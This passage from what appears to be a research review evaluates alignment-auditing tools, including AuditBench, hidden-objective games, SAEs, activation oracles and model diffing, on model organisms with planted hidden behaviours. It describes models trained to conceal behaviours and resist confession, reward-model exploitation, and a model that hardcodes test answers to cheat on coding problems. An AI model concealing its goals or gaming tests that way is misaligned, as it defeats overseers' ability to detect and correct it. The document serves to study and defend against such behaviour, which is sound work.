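This realism means each game produces very little data. Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's game, told VentureBeat that building the game's model was a "multi-month" project. The final sandbagging game allowed 240 person-hours for the audit alone and produced verdicts on five models.

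Researchers also can't get more data by having the same people play again, because auditors who know the answer can't investigate the same model blind, even with a different tool. Taylor and colleagues could reuse their five models in phase two only because they hadn't told the blue team its results. The team still began phase two with everything it had learned in phase one, so the two phases aren't a clean comparison of different kinds of access.

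Researchers could compare auditors who have the tool with auditors who don't, but auditors differ in skill, and *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls it near-impossible to recruit enough experts for meaningful statistics. They could also give the same auditors a new model each time, but one model may be harder than another. Once the answer is published, outsiders who have read about the chocolate recipes can't audit that model blind either. AI agents can audit the same model repeatedly if they start each attempt with no memory of the last and no knowledge of the published answer.

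## AI agents as the investigators

Because an AI agent can start from scratch each time, researchers can measure a tool's uplift directly by running the same audit many times with and without it. Researchers began replacing human participants with much simpler programs before language models could run an audit.

### Simulated users

In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) use a simulated user to decide, with little effort, which explanations are worth testing in a user study. The simulated user is an ordinary machine-learning model that receives the information a participant would see, such as a prediction and its explanation. It learns from labelled examples to answer the question the participant would face. If it can't learn to answer correctly, the explanation probably doesn't contain the answer, and there is little point in showing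 it to people.

For one of their questions, the researchers added a bug to a dataset on adults' incomes. They replaced the ages of 10% of the people who earned more than $50,000 with the average age, 38, as careless software might do when ages are missing. They trained many models, some on data with this bug and some without, and the simulated user had to say whether a given model had been trained on the faulty data. Eighty people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered the same question, with 20 people seeing each kind of information.

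| What they saw | Simulated user's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP explanations | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM (a model that is readable by design) | 100% | 64.4% |
| LIME explanations | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The simulated user ranked the explanations correctly, but its accuracy was a poor predictor of people's accuracy. People with SHAP explanations were wrong about a third of the time, even though the explanations contained everything needed for a perfect score. Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on large differences between simulated users.

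The ranking of the tools also changed with the task. When the question was whether increasing a feature would raise a model's output, LIME was best for both the simulated user (99.7%) and people (69.4%), and people using SHAP did no better than guessing.

The main limitation of simulated users for finding unknown bugs is that they learn from labelled examples of the same bug they later have to detect. They can show that an explanation would be enough for someone who knows what to look for. An investigator who doesn't know must first think of what the bug might be, which a language model can at least attempt.

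### An agent plays the hidden-objective game

In 2025, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had an AI agent play the same game that four human teams had played, investigating the model that exploits errors in reward models. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, it used these tools and suspected that the model recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

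To win, the agent had to find the objective behind such habits, and it did so in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

The improvement doesn't count as uplift in this report's sense, because the combined version had a much larger budget. If runs are independent and each succeeds 13% of the time, four runs have a 43% chance of including at least one success. This comparison is rough, because the combined version also had to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Both percentages may be too high for a new model, since the researchers developed and tested the agent on this same game.

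Bricken and colleagues concluded that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported that the SAE's success depended on its training data. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one trained without the invented documents about reward models. This fits the later analysis of the human game, in which an ordinary search found the documents equally well.

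Another agent by Bricken and colleagues holds hundreds of parallel conversations with a model to look for any concerning behaviour. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### How AuditBench works

Results from one model may not hold for others, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench from 56 models and ran every tool on all of them:

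1. They chose 14 behaviours. Some appear in almost any conversation, such as flattery. Others need the right context, such as giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy.
2. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to show each behaviour, in two ways. Some copies learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about a fictional AI called PRISM-4 that had the behaviour. Every model's instructions say that it is PRISM-4.
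3. They trained the models not to confess, also in two ways. A program tried to extract confessions, and a language model rewrote the successful ones to remove any admission. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate the rewritten answers. In Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), it also learns to avoid the original confessions.
4. They had an agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigate each model. It could write 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and then had ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. Another language model judged whether any guess was right.
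5. They repeated this 16 times for each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing confessions gives 56 models. The experiment includes 11,648 audits, while a game with human investigators produces only a handful of verdicts.

The training against confessions reduced them most in the models that had learned from documents. Sheshadri and colleagues report in a blog post about the benchmark that these models confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts before the training, compared with 9% for the models that had learned from conversations. After KTO, the rates were about 2% and 1%.

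The scoring is generous because an agent succeeds if one of its ten guesses is right. A developer with ten guesses would have to check them all. The benchmark also has no bug-free models, so it can't measure false alarms.

### Which tools helped

The agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it had only ordinary chat. The three best tools were black-box tools with "scaffolding", where a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts, runs them on the target and gives the agent the results.

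| Tool added to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. Petri is an automated auditor that turns short scenario descriptions into conversations with the target. The researchers ran Petri beforehand and gave the agent the 50 most suspicious transcripts. Honesty steering shifts the model's activations in a direction meant to make its answers more honest.

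Scaffolding raised the agent's success rate. Without it, the agent had to write its own prompts for text completion, user sampling and prefilling, and its success rate was between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than with chat alone.

The best tool's uplift of 22.5 percentage points also came mostly from one kind of model. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with SFT and 82.6% on those with KTO. This is unsurprising, because these models learned their behaviour from raw text and the tool has them write raw text. The scaffolded tools' gains were modest on models trained on conversations, and KTO removed most of those gains.

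There were five white-box tools: SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words it seems about to produce. On average, they helped only with the easiest models:

| How the model was trained | Average effect of white-box tools |
|---|---|
| Documents, then SFT | Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations, then SFT | Almost no change, at about 34% |
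| Documents, then KTO | 3.5 points worse than chat alone |
| Conversations, then KTO | 3.8 points worse than chat alone |

Activation oracles and steering based on prefilled confessions did best, each beating chat alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit for any type of model. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools lowered the agent's success rate, and none raised it by more than 2.1 points.

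These results are weaker evidence against white-box tools than they seem. The agent could ask a scaffolded tool for new batches of prompts and give it hints about what to try, but the SAE, oracle and logit lens tools each returned one fixed report based on 50 generic prompts. An agent that had just had a suspicious conversation couldn't run the SAE on it or ask the oracle a question of its own. The budgets were also only partly equal, because the 25,000-token limit covered the agent's own writing but not the helper model's work or the target's replies.

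### When a tool made the difference

AuditBench's strongest result for SAEs came from a model that is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. The model learned this behaviour from documents and then went through supervised fine-tuning. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the SAE. The SAE's report included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, so the agent questioned the model about AI policy until the bias became clear.

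This is a real example of an interpretability tool pointing an investigator towards a bug they didn't know about. However, the agent did better on the same model with other tools, succeeding in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with either scaffolded prefilling or scaffolded text completion. The model was also one of the 12 that the researchers had used to tune their tools, including the filters that select which SAE features the agent sees. The SAE might do worse on a similar model that wasn't used for tuning.

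For the model that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, no white-box tool helped. Scaffolded user sampling raised success to 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained version, both with SFT. The model's training data included many users from Anthropic, so when it wrote the user's messages, it often produced people who said they worked there. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies. An agent that only chatted with the model could easily miss the difference, because the model behaves normally with everyone else.

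### The tool-to-agent gap

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the agent that uses it, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. To measure the evidence separately, they ran each tool outside an investigation and gave its output to a language model, which immediately made ten guesses. They also gave a judge the right answer and asked whether individual outputs pointed to it. Some tools did well on these tests but didn't make the agent more successful. The researchers give three reasons for this gap.

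Agents sometimes underuse a good tool. In two thirds of the runs where they had the simple version of text completion, they never tried it. On the document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably revealed, agents with the simple version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. They also used prefilling badly, often starting the model's reply with words it would probably have chosen anyway. A helper model that writes a hundred prompts solves much of this problem, which may be why scaffolding helped so much.

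A noisy tool can also distract an agent from better ideas. Models with honesty steering often reported faults they didn't have, and agents wasted time investigating them. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone. Half of them used their tests to follow up ideas from Petri that agents with chat alone almost never considered, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself. Most of Petri's standard scenarios are about sabotage, so they were a poor guide to these behaviours. Petri did help agents identify one behaviour that takes several turns to appear, deferring to users who are wrong. They identified it in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for agents with chat alone. But they identified concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for agents with chat alone.

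Finally, an agent may see the evidence and still not think of the right explanation. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the answers expected by the tests. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but agents responded with generic questions about coding and puzzles. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and agents mistook this for sycophancy.

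Each reason calls for a different remedy. A better interface might fix underuse, and better filtering might fix distraction, but a tool that gives accurate hints may need a better investigator. The agent in AuditBench was one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that how a tool is packaged may matter less as agents improve.

### Natural language autoencoders and the hidden objective

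Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reused the hidden-objective game to test natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words. Bricken and colleagues' agents had relied on the training data to win, either by searching it or by using an SAE trained on it. In the new test, the researchers trained both the NLA and the SAE only on generic text, and in some conditions the agent couldn't search the training data.

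The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent because it didn't know about the published game. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. These figures can't be compared with Bricken and colleagues' 13%, which came from a different agent with different tools.

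In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to show an odd habit, such as adding chocolate to a recipe, and read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations during the answer. Some of these descriptions identified the habit as an example of known biases in reward models. The SAE had features for individual habits, including chocolate in recipes, but not for reward-model bias in general, and it didn't reliably help in any condition. The NLA helped the agent connect the habits to their common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of habits it found.

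The NLA also helped agents that could search all of the training data. It didn't help those that could search only the pretraining data, the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents. These agents usually found the documents quickly by searching for "reward model", and the NLA was almost a hindrance. They did better than agents with all the data, which tended to assume that the problem came from later training and searched there. So a tool's uplift can depend on what other resources the investigator has, and giving an investigator more data can make the audit harder.

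This is among the best evidence so far that a white-box tool can help find a hidden cause, but there are two reasons for caution. The researchers applied the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found signs of the hidden objective. NLAs at a later layer mentioned individual habits but not reward models, and an investigator with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The NLA also started as a copy of the model under study, so it had already learned about the invented research. A developer could do the same with a real model, but starting from a copy makes it harder to tell how much of the NLA's output came from the activations and how much came from what it had already learned.

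The researchers also added a clause to the scoring rules to accept evidence from inside the model, which they thought the earlier rules undervalued. They checked the automated scorer against 22 reports they had graded by hand, then kept the rules fixed. The change seems reasonable, but it probably favours a tool that produces this kind of evidence.

### When asking the model doesn't help

Many AuditBench models reveal their behaviour in ordinary conversation, even if they don't disclose it when asked. White-box tools should be more useful when a model's answers and explanations reveal little. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark by Zhong and colleagues, tests this with more than 720 models that each follow a hidden rule.

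*How to train your model organism* (2026) describes one scenario in which a model reads a description of a car and answers yes or no to whether someone should buy it. The description has ten fields, including the car's colour, horsepower, number of seats and price. The model's rule is a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no tests. A simple rule, invented here as an example, might be to buy any car with more than 250 horsepower. The agent sees some cars and the model's decisions about them, then has to predict what the model will decide about new cars.

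Some models learned to give a true explanation with their answers, some learned to give a false one, and others gave none. Every agent saw the same cars and decisions, and some also saw a tool's output for those cars. This comparison is fairer than AuditBench's because no tool benefits from a better choice of prompts.

For models that gave false explanations or none, agents did better with tools based on gradients, which estimate how much each field affects the decision. Agents given SAEs, the logit lens or a circuit-tracing tool did no better than agents given only the cars and the model's decisions. The scores from these tools mostly depended on which field was being examined, whether or not the model used it. Whether a field mattered to the decision explained about 56% of the variation in the scores of one of the gradient methods, but less than 2.5% for the tools that didn't use gradients.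 On X-rays, a tool with this flaw would report a hospital token whenever the image contains one, even if the classifier ignores it.

*Pando* treats its negative results as informative because a tool that can't pick out the right field from a list of ten is unlikely to do better in a real audit. This argument is strong for tools that claim to show what caused a decision, but weaker for SAEs as a source of ideas, because a *Pando* agent doesn't need ideas about where to look. In the AI regulation case, the SAE helped by suggesting a topic, which the agent then tested by asking questions. The gradient methods' success may also not carry over to open-ended audits, where nobody has divided the input into ten labelled fields.

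### Comparing a model with its earlier version

None of AuditBench's 13 sets of tools lets the agent compare the target with the original Llama model. This kind of comparison, called model diffing, narrows the search because the investigator only has to explain what changed. For example, if the X-ray classifier began to rely on tokens after an update, an engineer could look for images on which the old and new versions disagree.

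Sheshadri and colleagues describe a method by Minder and colleagues (2025) in which an agent compares a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. This agent was significantly better at working out what the fine-tuning was about than agents that could only prompt the model. Minder and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning changes a small part of a model's internal representations in a way that people can interpret. That makes comparing activations a promising way to find planted bugs, but it is also a reason to suspect that planted bugs are too easy a test for this kind of tool.

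A simpler alternative to white-box diffing is also available. An investigator could give both versions the same prompts and ask a language model to describe how the answers differ. Kempf and colleagues (2026) argue for such baselines in *Simple LLM baselines are competitive for model diffing*. As with SAEs and linear probes, a diffing tool should beat this direct comparison of outputs, as well as an agent that only chats, before anyone concludes that it needs access to activations.

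All of these methods need an earlier version of the model without the bug. Developers usually have one if the bug arose in fine-tuning, but not if it was there from the start.

### Can agents stand in for people?

A tool that gives an agent 20 points of uplift may not give a person the same. In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared simulated users with the three fraud analysts from Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment. They trained each simulated user on 1,000 purchases and tested it on 500 that the analysts had also reviewed. The table shows the share of possible revenue that each lost through wrong decisions.

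| What they saw | Simulated users | Analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Details and risk score | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| The same, with TreeInterpreter | 7.1% | 10.0% |
| The same, with SHAP | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| The same, with LIME | 10.3% | 11.6% |

None of the explanations made a statistically significant difference for either group, and Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence that simulated users can predict the results of a user study. The evidence is weak, since two small experiments can easily both fail to detect an effect. On average, simulated users lost less with two of the three explanations, while analysts lost slightly more with all three. The simulated users also predicted analysts' decisions on individual purchases no better than the fraud model's own score did.

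Chen and colleagues' results are more encouraging because the explanations that helped simulated users most also helped people. But in both comparisons, the simulated users were classifiers trained on labelled examples. A language-model agent is more like a human auditor because it has to plan its own investigation, though this also gives it more ways to behave differently from a human.

AI agents make some of the same mistakes as people. Bricken and colleagues' agents fixated on early hypotheses, as did the human team that expected the model Yew to be more capable than it was. That team also showed a version of the tool-to-agent gap when it distrusted probes that were right about Cedar. The agents sometimes lost track of what they had learned during a long investigation, a mistake less typical of people. The researchers say this limits what agents can show about which tools would help people.

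Because of these differences, a tool's uplift could be larger or smaller for an agent than for a person. An agent can read hundreds of feature labels in the time a person needs for a few, so a long list might help an agent and overwhelm an engineer. But an engineer might recognise the hint about programming problems that AuditBench's agents missed. A person may also work with an agent, as in Treutlein and colleagues' game, where the auditor found saboteurs that the agent had missed in its summaries. Testing either one alone would not have measured how well they did together.

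If agents will do the audits, it matters less whether they are good stand-ins for people. Anthropic already uses agents to help check its models before release, and a developer who does this wants to know how much a tool helps the agent itself. That measurement can go out of date quickly, because a more capable agent might make better use of an SAE, or might find so much through ordinary chat that the SAE adds nothing.

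## Experiments on the testbeds: are planted bugs like natural ones?

A tool that helps agents find planted bugs may not help them find natural ones, mainly because planting a bug may leave marks that a natural bug would not. Suppose an experimenter trains the X-ray classifier to rely on the hospital token by showing it thousands of images that all contain one. Its activations might then shift towards "token" for any picture, even a photograph of a dog. A tool that detects this shift would do very well in the experiment but could miss the same shortcut in a classifier that learned it by accident.

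### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Researchers usually make model organisms by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished language model further on data about one behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found something close to the imagined shift. They studied 33 model organisms. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six gave bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, and six played the word game Taboo. The last showed a preference for cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

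Their method needs both the fine-tuned model and the original, but not the training data:

1. They ran both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. For each of the first five positions in a passage, they took the activation from the middle layer of each model and subtracted one from the other. Averaging over all $N$ passages gives the activation difference at position $j$:

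$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{original}}_{j}(x_i)\right)$$

3. They translated this difference into words. One way was the logit lens. Another was Patchscope, which inserts the difference into a prompt that gets the model to repeat whatever word it is given, then records the word that comes out.
4. They also added a scaled-up version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 unrelated requests.

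The average difference on random web text revealed a lot about a model's special topic, though it should have revealed little if fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles that topic. For the model that gives risky financial advice, Patchscope produced words such as "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist and added the difference, it wrote about "a cozy cat coffee", although its training data never mentioned cats.

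To measure how much these traces revealed, Minder and colleagues asked an AI agent to work out what each model's fine-tuning was about. The agent could send a limited number of prompts to both versions of the model, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. Agents that also saw the traces did more than twice as well at identifying the general objective as agents that could only prompt, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

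Minder and colleagues treat this result mainly as a warning about the models, although at face value it would be one of the largest benefits from a white-box tool so far. They suspect the models overfitted, because every training example shared a topic and a model could reduce its errors by always leaning towards it. When they removed the shift from the activations, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, which fits this explanation. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though some models then learned the intended behaviour less well.

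### How strong is a trojan's trigger?

With trojans in image classifiers, the equivalent worry is that the network learns the trigger more strongly than it would learn an accidental shortcut. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, define what "strongly" means here. Let $g(k)$ be how well a network does, on average, on images with some feature when exactly $k$ of its training images had that feature. The feature's strength is the benefit of one more such image:

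$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more picture of it helps a network recognise that breed a good deal, while grass is a weak feature because one more picture with grass in it changes very little.

Khaddaj and colleagues then assume, without claiming to have shown it for trojans in general, that a trojan's trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They argue that if some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first. They built a detection method on this assumption, and it worked against a variety of standard attacks, which suggests that the usual ways of planting a trojan tend to produce very strong features.

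However, a planted trigger can be the same kind of thing as a natural one. Khaddaj and colleagues planted a trojan by pasting hats onto training pictures of cats without changing the labels. Adding a hat to other pictures then pushed the classifier towards "cat". Adding a tennis ball to a picture also pushed a classifier towards "tennis ball", even though they hadn't touched the training data. They conclude that no method can tell triggers from ordinary features without some assumption about one or the other.

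It's less clear that strength makes a trigger easier for people to find. In Casper and colleagues' surveys, people were no better at recognising the triggers that worked more often. Reliability in this sense isn't quite the same as strength in Khaddaj and colleagues' sense, but the two should be related. Strength may make a trigger easier to find with a method that looks for strong features, but not with one that tries to draw the trigger.

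### One behaviour, seven ways of planting it

If planting a behaviour leaves marks on a model, different planting methods should leave different marks. AuditBench's results varied with the training method, but its models also differed in how readily they showed their behaviour. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski and colleagues held that readiness constant. They trained 61 models from two small language models, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, each with about a billion parameters. Each trained model had one of three harmless behaviours: giving false advice about baking cakes, such as setting the oven to 450°F; favouring Italian food; or bringing submarines into any discussion of the military.

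The researchers planted these behaviours after a model's ordinary training in three ways:

- The model imitated conversations that showed the behaviour.
- The model trained on invented documents that described the behaviour indirectly.
- The model saw pairs of answers and learned to prefer the one with the behaviour. This is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

They did each of these once with relevant data alone and once with an equal amount of unrelated data added, which makes six methods. The seventh, integrated DPO, introduced the behaviour during OLMo's own preference training instead of in a separate step. Szablewski and colleagues could rerun that stage with modified data because OLMo's developers have published the original data, about 378,000 pairs of answers. The altered or added pairs made up less than 2.5% of the total. This method is closer to how a natural bug might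 arise, from a small part of a large and varied dataset.

To make a behaviour equally strong across versions of a model, the researchers gave each version 435 relevant prompts, measured how often its answers showed the behaviour, and adjusted the length and speed of training until the versions roughly matched. The OLMo cake models gave false advice in 23–31% of answers, the Italian food models showed their preference in 9–15%, and the submarine models brought up submarines in 75–81%. On 1,000 unrelated prompts, the trained models showed the behaviour at most 1% of the time. The researchers left two submarine models out of the main results because an investigator could identify the behaviour from their ordinary answers.

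The experiments used four tools: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens resembles the logit lens, but first estimates how the model's later layers would transform an activation. In the main tests, each tool was applied to the difference between the planted model and a reference model without the behaviour, using prompts unrelated to that behaviour. With oracles and steering, an AI investigator that didn't know the behaviour had to name it. With the two lenses, a judge counted the relevant words, knowing what the behaviour was. The lens results therefore measure how much evidence each tool produced, but don't show whether anyone could have used that evidence.

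### What changed with the training method

The tools' success varied widely between training methods even when the behaviour was equally strong. Integrated DPO gave the lowest or second-lowest score for activation oracles and steering in essentially every comparison. The Italian food model was an exception for the logit lens.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models to imitate the answers of a "teacher" that had the behaviour. Teacher and student came from different base models. Activation oracles did much worse on most of these students:

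| How the model got its behaviour | Average success with activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Direct training, integrated DPO only | 10.8% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Imitating a teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Imitating a teacher trained with DPO afterwards | 6.0% |
| Imitating a teacher trained with integrated DPO | 4.8% |

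The students showed the behaviour about as often as their teachers, so they had learned it. One possible explanation is that the data researchers write to plant a behaviour has an unnatural style, and a model trained on it picks up the style as well. A student sees the behaviour only in the teacher's normal answers, so it learns the behaviour without the unnatural style.

The lowest percentages in the table are hard to distinguish from complete failure, because they are close to what chance agreement could produce. The researchers estimated chance agreement by having the judge for one behaviour score models trained to have a different one. With activation oracles, the resulting threshold was at most 6.4%, and almost all of the false matches came from a single prompt about a dystopian future with intelligent machines.

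Mixing in unrelated data, the remedy that had worked for Minder and colleagues, was unreliable. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo models, it substantially lowered success in two, substantially raised it in two and made little difference in four, even though the ratio of unrelated to planted data was ten times what Minder and colleagues had needed to see an effect.

Submarine models trained on fully synthetic examples were also generally harder to interpret than those trained on rewritten real ones. The order of the examples mattered little, but Szablewski and colleagues tested this only on cake models, which most tools interpret poorly anyway.

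These experiments used very small models with trivial behaviours, and integrated DPO changes only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect that a behaviour acquired earlier in training would be even harder to detect. Even their most realistic models contain a behaviour that somebody chose and wrote examples of. The results therefore show that the usual ways of planting bugs can make them too easy to find, but not how much the harder planted bugs still differ from natural ones.

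### Are model organisms damaged?

Planting a behaviour can also harm the rest of the model. In a forum dispute in 2026, a group of alignment researchers argued that many published model organisms are "fried". Compared with the original models, they were worse at following instructions and had less coherent preferences, even when they still did well on tests of general knowledge. Some also repeated their training material for no reason. In one set of AuditBench models, about 15% of answers mentioned the fictional AI or company from the invented documents, sometimes in reply to questions unrelated to AI.

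One of AuditBench's developers replied that these versions were built on Qwen models, while the main results came from Llama models. The developers had also trained the Qwen versions without written reasoning, which probably explained why their reasoning had broken down. Another commenter thought "fried" was too strong, and said the organisms were still about as good at being assistants. But he agreed that their planted behaviours were more noticeable than they should be in a hard auditing test. This last point matters most for judging interpretability tools.

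A third group said leaked training material was common in other organisms too. Their method has a model complete many texts, then ranks the completions by how much more likely they are under that model than under a trusted one. They reported that an auditor given the top-ranked texts found 73% of AuditBench's behaviours on average, more than with any other tool. They also pointed out that a truly deceptive model would probably not leak in this way, so a tool that depends on leaks could look far better than it is.

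*How to train your model organism* measures such damage and tests whether it affects interpretability tools. The researchers compare an organism's general knowledge and conversation quality with those of its original model, and check whether a judge can tell the two models' written reasoning apart. They also apply Minder and colleagues' test and count how many words from Patchscope relate to the planted behaviour.

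They examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' OLMo models. On a ten-point test of conversation, the original model scored 5.34. The Italian food model that learned from conversations mixed with unrelated data scored 3.79, while the one trained with integrated DPO scored 5.16, within the margin of error of the original. Duplicated data may have caused part of the damage from mixing. Szablewski and colleagues discovered late on that about 36% of the unrelated data they had used for two of their methods was duplicated.

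Minder and colleagues' trace was much less general than their paper suggests. Only the two cake models trained on documents had a clear trace, with 23–25% of the words related to baking. For the other 17 models, the figure was below 6%. Most of the organisms in the original study had also learned false facts from documents, so the trace may mainly be a problem with that method. Other marks are possible, since activation oracles could still read many of the models that lacked this trace.

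### Where the two studies agree

*How to train your model organism* also repeated the tests of activation oracles and the logit lens on the 19 models, and its results broadly matched those of Szablewski and colleagues. In both studies, a tool's success depended on how researchers planted a behaviour, even when the behaviour was equally strong, and adding unrelated data was not a dependable fix. In the cake models trained on documents, the added data left the trace about as strong as before. In a new set of medical models, it made the written reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. These models had picked up the style of the added conversations, including frequent use of bullet points.

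The papers differ over what makes an organism realistic. Szablewski and colleagues want harder test cases, while *How to train your model organism* calls for models that stay close to the original, which are sometimes easier to interpret. Without a reference model for comparison, the logit lens revealed more about organisms that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement). Most of this correlation came from the difference between DPO and imitation. In 96% of pairs, the lens revealed more about the DPO model. Activation oracles showed no such pattern. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 19 models, but they are a good reason not to assume that a more realistic bug is always harder to find.

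The researchers found a similar effect when they retrained 80 of *Pando*'s car-buying models with DPO, keeping the same hidden rules. The original models had lost much of their ability to reason naturally in writing, and retraining restored a good deal of it. The logit lens improved most on the models that recovered most of their general abilities, with its accuracy on one model rising from 56% to 76%. Damage to the models may therefore explain some of the logit lens's poor performance in *Pando*.

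Comparing the retrained models only with one another would have been misleading. Agents did better on the models with more general ability, but so did an agent that saw only a list of cars and decisions. That agent never used the models, so damage to them can't have affected its results. The likely reason is that simpler rules are easier to guess and also do less harm when researchers plant them. The correlation disappeared once the researchers accounted for the rules' complexity. Comparing each model before and after retraining avoids this problem because its rule stays the same.

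Their remedy for damage is to average the planted model's weights with those of the original:

$$W = (1 - q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{planted}}$$

In the medical model examined most closely, which recommended more aggressive treatment for young patients, the bias was as strong at $q = 0.8$ as at $q = 1$ and became too weak only at 0.6 and below. As $q$ fell, the model recovered medical knowledge and its reasoning became more natural. Lowering $q$ is an easy way to make a model organism less damaged, but a model could pass all of these checks and still differ from a natural one in ways nobody has thought to measure.

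### Too easy, or merely different?

A planted bug is too easy to find if it has a telltale mark that a natural bug would lack. The effect on uplift depends on who can see the mark. If the model repeats its training material in conversation, agents without the tool will find the bug too. This raises the baseline and leaves little for the tool to add, so a good tool may appear useless. If the mark is only in the activations, as with Minder and colleagues' trace, the baseline stays low and the white-box tool gets credit for finding something the experimenters left there by accident.

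A planted bug can also differ from a natural one without being easier to find overall. In *How to train your model organism*, an AI auditor had to identify a planted bias about patients' race, gender or age in each medical model. Among the models with the race bias, the Jacobian lens revealed more in those with more medical knowledge. Among those with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that were better at conversation. All three white-box tools helped the auditor identify the race bias, but honesty steering made the auditor less successful with the age bias. Neither passing nor failing a test like this shows how a tool would do on a natural bug.

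If an easy bug helps every tool equally, the scores are too high but the best tool still comes first. Rankings become unreliable when the way a bug is planted helps one tool more than another, as training on documents helped scaffolded text completion in AuditBench. Similarly, integrated DPO made bugs harder to find with activation oracles and steering, but not always with the logit lens.

Few rankings hold up when the training method changes. Szablewski and colleagues scored their tools on different scales, so they don't rank them overall, and their ranking of training methods from easiest to hardest often changed with the behaviour or the base model. Two patterns are more stable. The first is that tools generally do better when they can compare a model with a version that lacks the bug, if they find anything at all. But planting a bug leaves some marks that are visible only in such a comparison.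 For example, activation oracles did about equally well on all the Italian food models without a reference model, but their results varied greatly between those models when they had one.

The other pattern is that SAEs do poorly, as they did in AuditBench regardless of the training method. Szablewski and colleagues tried them on 12 Gemma models, and with unrelated prompts only one model produced more relevant features than expected by chance. With prompts about the military, all five submarine models did, but an investigator would have to suspect that the bug involved the military before choosing those prompts. The researchers used only one SAE on one small model, so this is weak evidence about SAEs in general. But it makes it less likely that SAEs did poorly in AuditBench just because of how its developers planted the bugs.

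## Tests built on behaviour that nobody planted

If planting a bug affects which tools can find it, researchers can instead use behaviour that a model already has. To establish ground truth, they can change one thing in the input and measure whether the behaviour changes. For example, an engineer can cover the hospital token and run the classifier on the X-ray again. This tests whether the classifier relies on the token, regardless of how it came to do so.

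A tool is then useful if it helps someone predict the result before anyone runs the experiment. Researchers call this standard counterfactual simulatability, meaning that a good explanation of a behaviour helps people predict what the model would do on a different input.

*ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) is an early automated test of this general kind. GPT-4 read a small language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about invented scenarios, then predicted its answers to new versions of them. None of the four kinds of explanation tested improved these predictions when averaged over 12 topics. The researchers had to design templates for the scenarios, so the test covered only behaviour that those templates could bring out.

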